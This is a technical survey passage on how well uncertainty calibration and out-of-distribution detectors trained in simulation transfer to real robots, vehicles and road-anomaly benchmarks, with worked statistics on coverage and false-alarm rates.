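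The rate of empty sets over many images can reveal that something is wrong, even without labels. Chenni and colleagues stress that nothing in the output reveals these failures, but that is true only of single images. An empty set always misses the truth, so if the guarantee holds, the share of empty sets can't exceed α in the long run. It was above α in all six rows of the table. On Sunlamp at a 70% target, 72.4% of sets were empty, while the guarantee allows at most 30%. The check is much weaker on Lightbox at a 90% target, where 11.6% of sets were empty and the limit is 10%. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take a couple of thousand independent images. A low rate of empty sets would not prove that coverage is adequate.

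### Calibration on translated images

Chenni and colleagues restored much of the lost coverage by changing only the calibration images. They used CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one collection to the style of another without matched pairs. It gave the renderings the noise, dark surfaces and glare of the photographs. A rendering's label remains correct after conversion as long as the satellite's outline and landmarks stay in place. DUNIT, which translates objects separately from the background, gave coverage within half a percentage point of CycleGAN's.

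At a 90% target, calibrating on CycleGAN's images gave coverage of 93.6% on Lightbox and 92.9% on Sunlamp. At a 95% target, coverage was slightly below target, at 94.5% and 93.7%. Silent failures fell to between 1.3% and 3.3% across both translators and the three targets in the table.

The translated images still did not match the real ones. At a 70% target, coverage on Lightbox was 92.1%, about 22 percentage points too high, which implies that the translated and real scores are still at least about 0.22 apart. The translated images were harder for the network than most of the photographs, possibly because the added glare hid some landmarks. The remaining error therefore mostly raised coverage above the target, which is safer than lowering it, but the method does not ensure this. A translator that produced slightly too clean images would make the sets too small again.

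The repair also makes the sets much larger. In two example photographs, the median disk radius at a 90% target rose from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The best single estimate of the spacecraft's pose is an average over the set, and its median position error on Lightbox rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimeters. At a 70% target, the error was only 3.3 centimeters and coverage was still 92%, so Chenni and colleagues suggest a moderate target. But they could measure that coverage only because they had labels for the photographs, and a mission without labels would have only the nominal guarantee of 70%.

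The test was favorable in other ways too. The photographs show a laboratory mock-up, all the results come from one landmark network, and the translators were trained on unlabelled photographs of the same kind as the test images. A real mission may have few such images before it arrives, and a lighting condition missing from them could reduce coverage again.

*Perceive With Confidence* (2024) describes a related approach for indoor navigation, calibrated in either real environments or simulated ones built from real-world data. The method enlarges a detector's bounding boxes until they enclose the true obstacles in enough of the calibration environments. If new environments resemble the calibration environments, the rate of missed obstacles stays below a chosen limit with high probability. When calibration is done in simulation, the guarantee depends on how well the simulated environments represent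 the ones where the robot will work.

### Can a Q-Q plot show that simulated and real images match?

Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* that calibration in simulation could carry over to real roads unchanged. Their system uses a vision-language model to write driving plans, and conformal prediction to turn the model's confidence about objects into a lower bound on the chance that it is right. They calibrated the system on about 3,000 objects in 542 images from the driving simulator CARLA and tested it on 50 real scenes. They presented a Q-Q plot as evidence that the simulated and real data are identically distributed.

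A Q-Q plot compares two distributions quantile by quantile, and its points lie on the diagonal if the distributions match. Bhatt and colleagues plotted only the confidence of correct predictions, but calibration uses the nonconformity score of every object, which is 1 minus the confidence in its true class. Misclassified objects tend to have the highest scores, so leaving them out removes the part of the distribution where a shift matters most.

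A plot of this kind can show perfect agreement even when coverage on real data is well below its target. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of simulated objects and 70% of real ones, its confidence when right has the same distribution in both, and every error has a higher nonconformity score than any correct prediction. All the points then lie on the diagonal. At a 90% target, the threshold set in simulation accepts 90 of every 95 correct predictions and no errors. On real data, it accepts the same share of correct predictions, but only 70% of predictions are correct, so coverage is 0.70 × 90/95, or about 66%.

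A Q-Q plot of all the nonconformity scores would be better evidence, since coverage depends on the scores and not on how the images look, but it still couldn't establish exchangeability. With 50 independent real scores, the true share below a given value could plausibly differ from the observed share by up to 19 percentage points, so a large shift can go undetected in a small sample. Exchangeability also concerns how cases depend on each other, which a Q-Q plot can't show because it sorts the scores. The CARLA set averages between five and six objects per image, and objects in one image share the same light and weather.

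Researchers need labels to know which predictions on real images are correct. With those labels, they can measure coverage directly or calibrate on the real images.

The driving results measure whether plans obeyed traffic rules, so they do not settle whether the coverage guarantee holds on real data. After further training on CARLA images, 4 of the 50 plans for real scenes broke a rule. All four scored below the 0.7 cut-off, so the system would have rejected them. This is encouraging, but the system would have accepted at most 46 plans, and even with no violations among 46, the true violation rate for accepted plans could still be about 6%.

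### Weights, safety margins and feedback

Several extensions of conformal prediction relax the exchangeability assumption, and each needs some other information about the real world in its place.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues described in 2019, requires the covariate-shift weight w(x) of every calibration case. The threshold is the score below which a share 1 − α of the total weight lies. The total includes the new case's own weight, which is assigned an infinite score because the label is unknown. Suppose 999 simulated images each have a weight of 1, and a new photograph has a weight of 150 because the simulator rarely produces anything like it. The calibration images carry only 999/1,149 of the weight, or 87%, so no finite threshold reaches a 90% coverage target and the prediction set has to include every label.

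Such a set is useless but not misleading. Wrongly estimated weights are a greater danger, and they are likely if simulated and real inputs overlap as little as they did in the disaster arena. Weighting also cannot correct for a simulator with the wrong friction.

Distributionally robust methods, such as the one Cauchois and colleagues proposed in 2020, need a limit on the size of the shift. The bound above gives a simple version. If the distance between the score distributions is at most 0.05, a developer who wants 90% coverage can calibrate for 95%. If the distance could be 0.10 or more, the target rises to 100% or higher, and the sets must include everything. The distance on SPEED+ was at least 0.596, so this approach would have given no useful sets there, even though calibrating for 95% would have achieved more than 90% coverage on both sets of photographs. A worst-case margin can be far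 larger than necessary, and finding the necessary margin takes real labels.

Adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès in 2021, needs no limit on the shift but does need feedback. After each case t, it updates the error rate that it uses to set the next threshold:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the last set missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a 90% target and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

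The guarantee covers the long-run average error rate, whatever the shift. With these settings and a starting value of α_1 = 0.1, the average error rate over the first 1,000 cases is guaranteed only to be within about 9 percentage points of the target. After 10,000 cases, the margin is about 0.9 points. A spacecraft that docks once does not have time for that many cases, and it will not receive the true pose after each image.

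### Warnings calibrated on simulated and true outcomes

A small number of real outcomes can be enough for calibration if a developer pairs each with the simulator's prediction. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses such pairs to calibrate a system that warns a driver of danger. A model predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and the system uses the prediction to compute a safety score, such as the distance to the nearest car. Calibration determines how low this score must be before the system gives a warning.

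The method keeps only the pairs in which the true outcome was unsafe. Suppose there are 30 of them and the system may miss at most 5% of dangerous situations. The system then stays silent only if the new predicted score is higher than all 30 of their scores. By the rank argument, if the new situation is dangerous, its score has a 1 in 31 chance of being the highest of the 31, so the chance of a missed warning is about 3.2%. With 19 or fewer unsafe examples, only a system that always warns can meet the formal guarantee for a 5% limit. A conventional statistical bound would require about 600 unsafe examples to certify a fixed threshold at the same limit with 95% confidence.

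The simulator does not have to be accurate for this guarantee to hold, because the calibration compares its predictions with real outcomes. A poor simulator instead leads to false alarms. Luo and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts whether a robot gripper will lift an object. With the limit on missed failures set at 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave a false alarm on 11% of successful grasps. When they replaced the model's predictions with random numbers, missed failures stayed within the limit, but the false alarm rate rose to 90–95%.

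Luo and colleagues had 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. The rate of missed warnings stayed within the theoretical limit, and the false alarm rate was generally well below 1%. The "simulator" for nuScenes was a network that predicts trajectories, and the grasping test used synthetic objects, so neither test involved a physical robot running a policy from simulation. Luo and colleagues pooled the recordings and split them at random, which makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable by design. Calibrating on Boston drives and testing on Singapore drives would have been harder.

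The guarantee does not depend on how common dangerous situations are, so developers can collect unsafe cases deliberately. But it applies to each situation separately and does not rule out misses occurring together. This may be acceptable to a driver who faces one dangerous situation in years, but much less so to a company whose whole fleet could fail in the same storm.

### Predicting a robot's own motion

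Real labels are easiest to get when a robot predicts its own motion, because it can measure where it ended up a moment later. Marques and Berenson (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration*, use such measurements in a method called LUCCa. The robot's approximate model predicts its next state as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with an ellipse around the most likely outcomes. The nonconformity score is the distance from the predicted center to the true state, in units of the predicted spread. LUCCa multiplies the Gaussian's covariance by

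ξ = q̂²/χ²

where q̂ is the conformal threshold and χ² is the squared distance that would contain 90% of outcomes if the model were right. For a state with four components, χ² is about 7.8. If the squared threshold turns out to be 31, ξ is about 4, and the ellipse becomes twice as wide in every direction.

Using a single factor for all situations can leave serious errors unnoticed. In a simulation with normal and slippery ground, ordinary split conformal prediction covered 100% of outcomes on normal ground but only 62% to 72% on slippery ground, even with calibration data from the same map. LUCCa avoids this by dividing states and actions into regions with a decision tree and giving each region its own factor. In tests of 30 simulated runs in each of four environments, a planner using LUCCa collided in at most 3% of runs, compared with 30% to 83% for a planner using the uncalibrated model.

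LUCCa needs calibration data from the place where the robot will operate, while its successor, OCULAR, can use data from places that look similar. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) replace the robot's position on the map with a compressed camera view of the ground ahead, so a calibration factor learned on one icy road can apply to another. On three snowy roads in Isaac Sim, with a 90% target and no calibration data from the test road, OCULAR covered 90.1% to 91.0% of outcomes on ice, compared with 56.7% for the uncalibrated model.

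Marques and Berenson tested both methods only in simulation, on a point mass that the controller accelerates in two dimensions. OCULAR also assumes that ice is equally slippery on every map. This is easy to arrange within one simulator, but real ice can look like simulated ice and have different friction, which would make the factor learned in simulation wrong. The guarantee covers predictions one step ahead, but the planner relies on a heuristic for longer ones.

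In *Lies We Can Trust*, Marques, Ghaffari and Berenson (2025) tested a related method on hardware. They calibrated it with 237 real movements of a small wheeled robot, about two minutes of driving. On 4,511 further movements, its prediction regions contained the robot's true position and heading 90.4% of the time, against a target of 90%. Two standard filters without calibration reached 73.5% and 70.6%. A version that used LUCCa's score but a single factor for all situations reached 91.8%. With only 237 calibration cases, chance typically moves coverage by about two percentage points, so the difference between the two calibrated methods means little.

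Much of the improvement came simply from having real data. When Marques and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the errors in the same 237 movements, coverage was about 87%. The conformal method added the last three percentage points and a guarantee, but its regions were more than ten times as large on average. The researchers also shuffled all the recorded movements before dividing them, so the calibration and test data came from the same robot under the same conditions. If the wheels wore down or the floor changed, the robot would need new recordings.

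## Do out-of-distribution detectors trained in simulation work on real robots?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector trained in simulation can catch most faults on a real robot if developers set its alarm threshold using a few minutes of data from that robot's normal motion. There is much less evidence that a threshold set in simulation works on a real robot.

Detectors trained in simulation can fail on real robots because a real robot never moves exactly like its simulated version. Suppose a detector scores how unusual a humanoid's joint movements are, and normal walking in simulation never scores above 2. On the real robot, motor delays and sensor noise raise the scores for normal walking to between 3 and 4, while a slipping foot scores between 3.5 and 6. With a threshold of 2, every normal step sets off the alarm. A threshold of 4 ends the false alarms but misses slips that score below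 4. No threshold separates normal walking from slipping completely, because their scores overlap.

Developers can make a detector more tolerant by randomly varying friction, weight and sensor noise in its training runs, but this can also make it miss real problems. If the simulated floors range from rubber to ice, the detector learns to treat sliding on ice as normal.

An early approach used no threshold. *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (Rana and colleagues, 2021) combined an ensemble of simulation-trained policies with a handcrafted controller, weighting each of the two in inverse proportion to its variance. If the ensemble's variance is nine times the controller's, the controller has 90% of the influence on the robot's action. The combination did better than either part alone on two real-world tasks. But like the drone controller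 of Kahn and colleagues, it can fail if all the networks share the simulator's mistakes.

### A monitor for a humanoid robot

*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the motion of a Unitree G1 humanoid 50 times a second. It runs alongside the robot's control policy without changing it. The researchers recorded trained policies controlling a simulated robot as it walked, threw and performed two dances in Isaac Lab. They then used the recordings to train a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of recent steps.

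For each sensor channel, such as the angle of one joint, the network outputs an expected value μ and a variance σ². For walking, it predicts the current reading from the previous reading and action. For the other tasks, it compresses recent readings and reconstructs the current one from the compressed version, which works poorly for motion unlike the training data. The score of an actual reading o is its negative log-likelihood:

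ℓ = ½ · (o − μ)²/σ² + ½ · log(2πσ²)

If a reading is off by 0.3, the first term is 4.5 when the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.5 when it predicts 0.3. The same deviation therefore produces a larger term for a joint that normally moves predictably.

The alarm goes off if any channel's score exceeds its highest value in normal calibration data by more than five standard deviations. It also goes off if the average over all channels exceeds its own limit, which has a margin of three standard deviations. Checking channels separately matters because a fault in one motor may barely change the average. An optional range check adds an alarm for any reading outside its calibrated limits. The whole calculation takes 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds available at each step.

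What an alarm means depends on the calibration data. If developers calibrate on simulated runs, the monitor shows where the real robot departs from the simulator, which helps them find set-up mistakes. For example, Munn and colleagues discovered while connecting the monitor to the robot that the control gains of its wrist motors were too low. If developers instead calibrate on normal runs of the real robot, constant differences from the simulator, such as sensor noise and delay, count as normal, and the alarm responds only to new events. However, a fault already present during calibration also counts as normal.

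In simulation, the researchers tested RAPT on 4,096 parallel copies of the robot for each task. Half ran normally and half had one of 15 kinds of fault, including faulty sensors, changed physics and communication errors. They compared detectors at the same false positive rate, with false alarms in 0.5% of normal episodes. RAPT detected 72% of the faulty episodes on average, compared with 38% for the strongest of four older detectors, a difference of 34 percentage points. The paper's summary gives the improvement as 37%, which matches the gap between RAPT without the range check (75%) and the older detector with it.

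The thresholds for the physical robot came from three one-minute normal runs. The test used 78 other runs, 63 of which had a problem such as a push, a collision, an added load or a motor failure. RAPT with the range check detected 56 of the 63 (89%) and raised a false alarm in one of the 15 normal runs (6.7%), a deliberately demanding run that lasted ten minutes. The older detector that did best in the simulated test detected only 18 of the 63 and raised two false alarms.

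Fifteen runs are too few to establish a difference between false positive rates of 6.7% and 0.5%. One false alarm in 15 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% for the true rate. If the true rate were still 0.5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 15 runs would be 7%. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.5%, the researchers would need about 600 normal runs in a row without an alarm.

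The detection rates of 72% and 89% are not directly comparable either. In simulation, Munn and colleagues fixed the false positive rate and measured the detection rate, whereas on the robot the threshold rule determined both. The faults were also different. The hardware test shows that a model of normal motion learned in simulation can be useful on a real humanoid, but not how often a threshold from simulation would have raised a false alarm.

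Three minutes is also a short time for calibration, since it provides only 9,000 readings per channel at 50 Hz. If the threshold were simply the highest of those scores, each new reading would have a 1 in 9,001 chance of exceeding it, by the rank argument used for conformal prediction. That is about one false alarm every three minutes for each channel, and a humanoid has dozens of channels. The margin of five standard deviations makes false alarms much rarer, but its size is a practical choice and comes with no guarantee.

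After an alarm, an engineer still has to find the cause. Munn and colleagues gave a language model a summary of which channels had departed from normal and when, along with joint movements and a camera frame. Its first choice from 21 categories of cause was correct in 12 of 16 real failures, and its top three included the correct cause in all 16. This diagnosis happens after the failure and isn't used to stop the robot.

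### False alarms per decision and per run

RAPT reports false positive rates per complete run, while other studies report them per window, a short stretch of motion that the detector examines on its own. The difference is large because a detector that decides at every step at 50 Hz makes 3,000 decisions a minute, so a 1% false positive rate per decision produces about 30 false alarms a minute. The table compares this with a detector that examines consecutive two-second windows.

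| False positive rate per decision | Decisions per minute | Average false alarms per minute | Normal minutes with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000 | 30 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 30 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 7% | 30 | 2.1 | 89% |
| 1 in 600,000 | 3,000 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

In the last row, a detector makes 50 decisions a second in one-minute episodes. To keep its episode-level false positive rate at 0.5%, its false positive rate per decision has to be about 6,000 times lower than 1%.

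The last column assumes that decisions are independent, but successive readings from a moving robot are not. One unusual but harmless step can set off many alarms in a row, so more minutes would be free of alarms than the table shows. The average number of alarms per minute does not depend on this assumption.

Episode-level rates also need a stated duration. If 0.5% of normal one-minute runs contain a false alarm, about 5% of ten-minute runs will contain one under the same conditions. The normal runs in the RAPT hardware test lasted from one to ten minutes, so the 6.7% rate applies to that mix of lengths.

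### From one simulator to another

In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested whether a detector's threshold transfers by training the detector in one simulator, Genesis, and running it in another, MuJoCo. The detector compares the current two seconds of motion with a two-second reference window of normal motion. They trained it on pairs of windows from separate simulated episodes. In some pairs, both episodes had the same physical settings, and in others, the second episode had new random values for properties such as mass and friction. The detector learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart, so it did not need a list of possible faults.

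Yu and Liu set the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from 2,000 normal Genesis pairs, which gives a 1% false positive rate. They then tested five robots in MuJoCo, including a quadruped, a humanoid and a small helicopter, with 10,000 normal and 10,000 abnormal windows for each robot and type of terrain. On flat ground, the false positive rate stayed at 1% and the detector caught 97% of abnormal windows. On rough terrain, the false positive rate rose to as much as 7% and detection fell to 80%. At 7%, two-second windows produce about two false alarms a minute.

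Detection looks better over whole episodes than over single windows, because a detector that misses one window can still raise an alarm at the next. At least 96% of abnormal episodes triggered an alarm for every robot and terrain. False alarms also accumulate over an episode, but Yu and Liu report them only per window.

The two simulators handle contact and numerical integration differently, and the researchers added random noise in MuJoCo, so the experiment does test transfer. But it can't show the effects of anything both simulators leave out, which may include bending parts, worn gears or falling battery voltage. The abnormal cases in MuJoCo also came from changing the same physical settings that the researchers had varied in training, so they were easier to anticipate than a loose cable or a software fault.

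The reference window also came from MuJoCo, so any constant difference between the simulators affected both windows, and the comparison could partly cancel it out. This design is sensible, but using it on a real robot requires a stretch of real motion known to be normal. The test does not show that a detector could recognize normal real motion from simulated references alone.

The study also used a physical robot, a four-wheeled Clearpath Jackal with a broken front axle that drove on laboratory floors, snow, mud and wet grass. The detector flagged all 2,160 abnormal trajectories. Its threshold apparently came from simulation. If so, this is the only hardware result in this section for a detector with a threshold set in simulation. But a detector that always raised the alarm would also have flagged all 2,160. To rule this out, the researchers would need to drive an undamaged Jackal over the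 same ground and count the false alarms. False alarms can make the robot's policy worse, because each alarm starts a new round of training and unnecessary training can degrade the policy.

### Unfamiliar scenes and failing runs

Unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) monitors the robot's behavior instead, using Sentinel, a system from 2024 that combines two monitors. The first checks whether a policy's plans are consistent over time. The policy plans several steps ahead and makes a new plan before finishing the old one, so successive plans overlap. At each step, the monitor samples many possible plans, measures how much the overlapping parts differ from those of the previous step, and adds the result to a running total. The total grows quickly if the plans keep switching between passing an obstacle on the left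 and on the right.

In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close boxes whose sizes and proportions differed from those in the training data. Agia set all thresholds using 50 normal simulated runs. Detectors that compared camera images with those from the normal runs flagged every successful run with an unfamiliar box. The consistency monitor flagged 7% of these successes and caught 99% of the failures. Both kinds of detector were calibrated and tested in the same simulator, so the move from simulation to reality did not cause the image detectors' false alarms.

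The first monitor checks for consistency, so it can miss a robot that steadily carries out the wrong plan. In tests where most failures were of this kind, it caught only 44%. Sentinel's second monitor therefore uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to check a video of the run for signs of progress. Together, the two monitors caught 93% of these failures, but the false positive rate rose by 7 percentage points.

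In a hardware test, a mobile robot pushed a chair up to a table, and Sentinel's threshold came from ten normal runs of that robot. In 20 further runs, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised a false alarm in one of the ten successes. But ten calibration runs are too few to guarantee a false positive rate of 5%. By the rank argument, a new normal run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so no finite threshold based on those runs can guarantee a rate below about 9%.

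The vision-language model needed no calibrated threshold, and it was more accurate on the real robot than in simulation. It caught nine of the ten real failures without a false alarm. Agia suggests that real images are closer than rendered ones to the model's training data. For such a model, the simulator can be the unfamiliar environment, and a simulated test may underestimate its accuracy on a real robot. However, the version Agia used took 14 seconds on average to respond, far too slow to stop a fall.

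### Thresholds for each environment

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its most reliable version trains a network to convert familiar observations into standard Gaussian noise. A new observation's score is the sum of the squared components of the network's output. In a simulated task where a robot places a square nut on a peg, each observation has 274 numbers. If the network has learned perfectly, familiar observations score about 274, with a standard deviation of about 23, and a much higher score suggests that something is wrong.

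The alarm threshold changes during the run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others. A form of conformal prediction sets the threshold so that at most 5% of successful runs should cross it at any point from start to finish. This limit holds only for runs that are exchangeable with those in the calibration data.

In simulation, thresholds set using successful runs in familiar conditions also worked reasonably well when the researchers moved a camera up by 10 centimeters partway through a run. They were less reliable on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The researchers changed the conditions by crumpling the towel and putting a spatula beside it, or by giving the robot a green towel when it had trained only with white and gray ones. With the same kind of thresholds, most versions of the detector became less accurate, and some flagged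 nearly every successful run. Thresholds set using successful runs in each changed environment worked better.

All the hardware thresholds came from robot runs, so this was not a failed transfer from simulation. The simulated and real tests also used different tasks and changes, and Xu and colleagues found that the real policies were more sensitive to their changes than the simulated policies were to the camera movement. The result suggests that even a threshold calibrated on the same robot can stop working when the scene changes.

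Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable. Successful runs in the changed environments were often slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Whether an alarm is false then depends on which runs the developer accepts as successes.

Setting a threshold for each environment also requires successful runs in that environment, which developers won't have if the environment changes in a way nobody expected.

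Speed limits which detectors developers can use. In the researchers' tests, the FAIL-Detect score took about 0.04 seconds per step. Their implementation of Sentinel's consistency monitor took 1.45 seconds because it sampled 256 plans each time, so they left it out of the hardware tests. Even 0.04 seconds is twice the time available at each step of a 50 Hz controller.

### A safety filter calibrated on 30 Jenga runs

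*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a system that uses uncertainty to replace a robot's action before it causes a failure, rather than only raising an alarm. The system learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each possible action. These predictions can be dangerously wrong. In one simulated example, a car heads into a forbidden area that is missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place.

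To identify unreliable predictions, the researchers train an ensemble of small networks to predict the world model's next state. They estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring the spread of the combined predictions and subtracting the average spread within each network's prediction. If this estimate exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the proposed action as unsafe and substitutes one predicted to be safe. If the substitute is also too uncertain, the robot can stop and ask for help.

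The hardware test used a robot arm that removes a block from a Jenga tower and places it on top. The world model learned from 720 runs of the real robot, and the researchers used 30 other real runs to set the uncertainty threshold, so the test did not measure transfer from simulation to reality. They calculated the 90th percentile of prediction uncertainty for each of the 30 runs and used the 28th smallest of these values as the threshold. If a new run resembles those 30, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its predictions will have uncertainty below the threshold.

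The guarantee still permits many false alarms. At the cameras' rate of 15 images a second, a normal run could have 90 flagged predictions a minute without violating it. A safety filter can tolerate more false alarms than a monitor that shuts the robot down, because a brief correction to the arm's movement is much less disruptive than an emergency stop.

Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The robot failed in 82% of the replays with a filter that ignored uncertainty and in 8% with one that used it. Because every original run had failed, these replays do not measure how often the filter interferes with good play.

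A separate test with a simulated car shows how much the threshold matters. All the unsafe states were outside the training data. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognized 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut recognition of safe states to 85%. If a developer raises the threshold on a real robot to stop false alarms, the loss of detection can be much larger than the reduction in false alarms, and the developer can measure that loss only with real examples of unsafe states.

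## Can synthetic anomalies show which detector will work on real roads?

Tests on synthetic anomalies can help developers choose between detectors, but they do not show how many real hazards the chosen detector will miss. An anomaly is something missing from the training data, such as a sofa on a highway. Real anomalies are rare and dangerous to stage, so researchers render synthetic ones in a simulator, paste them into photographs or create them with an image generator. A detector's score on these images will usually differ from its score on real ones, but the detector that does best on synthetic anomalies may still do best on real ones.

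Suppose three detectors miss the following shares of anomalous objects:

| Detector | Missed in the synthetic test | Missed on real roads |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 20% |
| C | 8% | 40% |

The synthetic test ranks the detectors correctly, so the rank correlation between synthetic and real miss rates is 1, the highest possible value. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is also 1, because each real miss rate is five times the synthetic one. A developer who uses the test to pick detector A chooses correctly, but would understate its real miss rate fivefold by reporting the synthetic rate of 2%. Neither correlation can reveal this error, because multiplying every synthetic miss rate by five leaves both unchanged.

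Most studies report Pearson correlations, but even when the correlation is high, someone relying on the synthetic test can pick the worse detector. If synthetic and real scores jointly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.8 means that two randomly chosen detectors rank in the same order on both tests about 80% of the time. At 0.35, this falls to 61%, compared with 50% by chance. Mistakes are more likely when the two detectors are close in quality.

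### Early benchmarks

In 2019, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues published a benchmark with a simulated half and a real half in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. For the simulated half, StreetHazards, they placed 250 objects, including kangaroos and pirate ships, in scenes from the CARLA simulator. For the real half, they treated motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies and removed every photograph containing one from a driving dataset's training images. They scored six methods by their false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

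MaxLogit, which treats a pixel as suspicious if even its highest raw class score is low, was the best method in both halves, with a false positive rate of 26.5% on simulated images and 14.0% on real ones. But dropout sampling came fifth on simulated images (79.4%) and second on real ones (16.6%). Across the six methods, the rank correlation between the two halves is 0.66. Hendrycks and colleagues trained separate networks for each half, so these results compare methods and don't show what happens when one network moves from simulation to reality.

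Hendrycks and colleagues rendered their anomalies because the light on an object pasted into a photograph can come from the wrong direction. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) overlaid objects such as cows and sofas on street photographs. With such images, a detector that reacts to signs of editing could outrank one that recognizes unfamiliar objects. Fishyscapes also included real photographs of objects on roads, to expose methods that had adapted to synthetic images.

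Real benchmarks can also rank detectors differently from one another. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs, in two sets. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web images whose anomalies are often large and can appear anywhere in the scene, and RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of mostly small objects on the road ahead. The researchers scored methods by average precision, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. The same three methods led on both sets, but one that came fourth of ten on RoadAnomaly21 came last on RoadObstacle21. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.60, so even a perfect simulation of one would not reliably predict how methods rank on the other.

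### Generated weather and generated objects

Image generators made more realistic tests possible. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) tested 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes. They adapted the generator Stable Diffusion to produce a street scene from a Cityscapes label map, which gives the class of every pixel, and added a phrase such as "in snow" to the text prompt. The label map also provided the correct answers for the new image. The method needed no real images of the new conditions.

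The researchers compared each network's segmentation score on generated images with its score on real ones. The correlation was 0.85 or 0.86 for night, rain and snow, 0.77 for fog and 0.71 for Indian roads. A larger generator raised the correlation to 0.89 for fog and 0.93 for Indian roads, but made little difference at night.

Developers could also rank the networks on ordinary Cityscapes photographs, without generating anything. The generated images predicted real performance at night better than these photographs did, with a correlation more than twice as high. In fog, the photographs did as well (0.78) as the images from the smaller generator.

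An overall correlation can also hide poor predictions for the classes that matter most. The correlation for riders ranged from 0.16 on Indian roads to 0.55 at night, and for bicycles on Indian roads it was −0.16. Generated images of India would therefore give a developer little help in choosing the network that best recognizes cyclists there.

These results concern accuracy under unfamiliar conditions. To test detection of unfamiliar objects, Loiseau and colleagues had the generator paint one of 42 kinds of object, such as an armchair or a zebra, into Cityscapes photographs. They measured how well each network's uncertainty identified the object and compared the results with those on RoadAnomaly21. The correlation was around 0.8 on several measures for 656 images hand-picked for realism. It was weaker on the full set of 23,040 images, so using more images did not make up for their poorer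 realism. All 40 networks used the same two uncertainty scores, so the test compared networks more than detection methods.

Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated weather and Indian scenes for temperature scaling. This lowered ECE on real images for 90% to 100% of the networks, depending on the weather, and for 29 of the 40 networks on Indian roads. Temperatures fitted on synthetic images helped the VisDA networks much less, probably because those networks had trained on the synthetic images, whereas Loiseau's had trained on photographs and the generated images imitated the target conditions. Real images still gave better corrections. A developer without labelled Indian images could not tell whether their network was among the 11 that did not improve on Indian roads.

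### Image filters and real weather

A filter that adds noise, blur or artificial snow to a photograph needs much less computation than an image generator. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) applied 15 such filters to Cityscapes photographs and compared segmentation networks' scores on the filtered images with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

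| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The high average does not hold for every kind of weather. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a filter's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Averaging over many filters probably measures a network's general robustness, which helps in most conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues write that researchers therefore no longer need to photograph such conditions, but their own results for fog and night contradict this for a team choosing a network for either condition.

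The correlation also depends on which networks are compared. Loiseau and colleagues measured 0.70 for an artificial fog filter of the same family, twice the 0.35 that Agnihotri and colleagues found. The two studies used different networks, and the strength of the fog may also have differed. Networks that range from very weak to very strong tend to give a higher correlation than networks of similar quality, even with the same test images. A developer choosing among a few leading networks is therefore likely to see a lower correlation than the published one.

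### When the ranking reverses

A network that copes well with bad weather may still be poor at detecting unfamiliar objects. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) scored nearly 100 submissions on both abilities in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* and found a correlation of −0.05 between them. The weather tests above therefore don't help in choosing an anomaly detector.

The challenge also reused the 656 images with generated objects. Submissions' scores on these images correlated at 0.69 with their scores on the real SegmentMeIfYouCan photographs. This supports the earlier result only imperfectly because the synthetic score, unlike the real one, also included how well a network labelled the ordinary parts of the scene.

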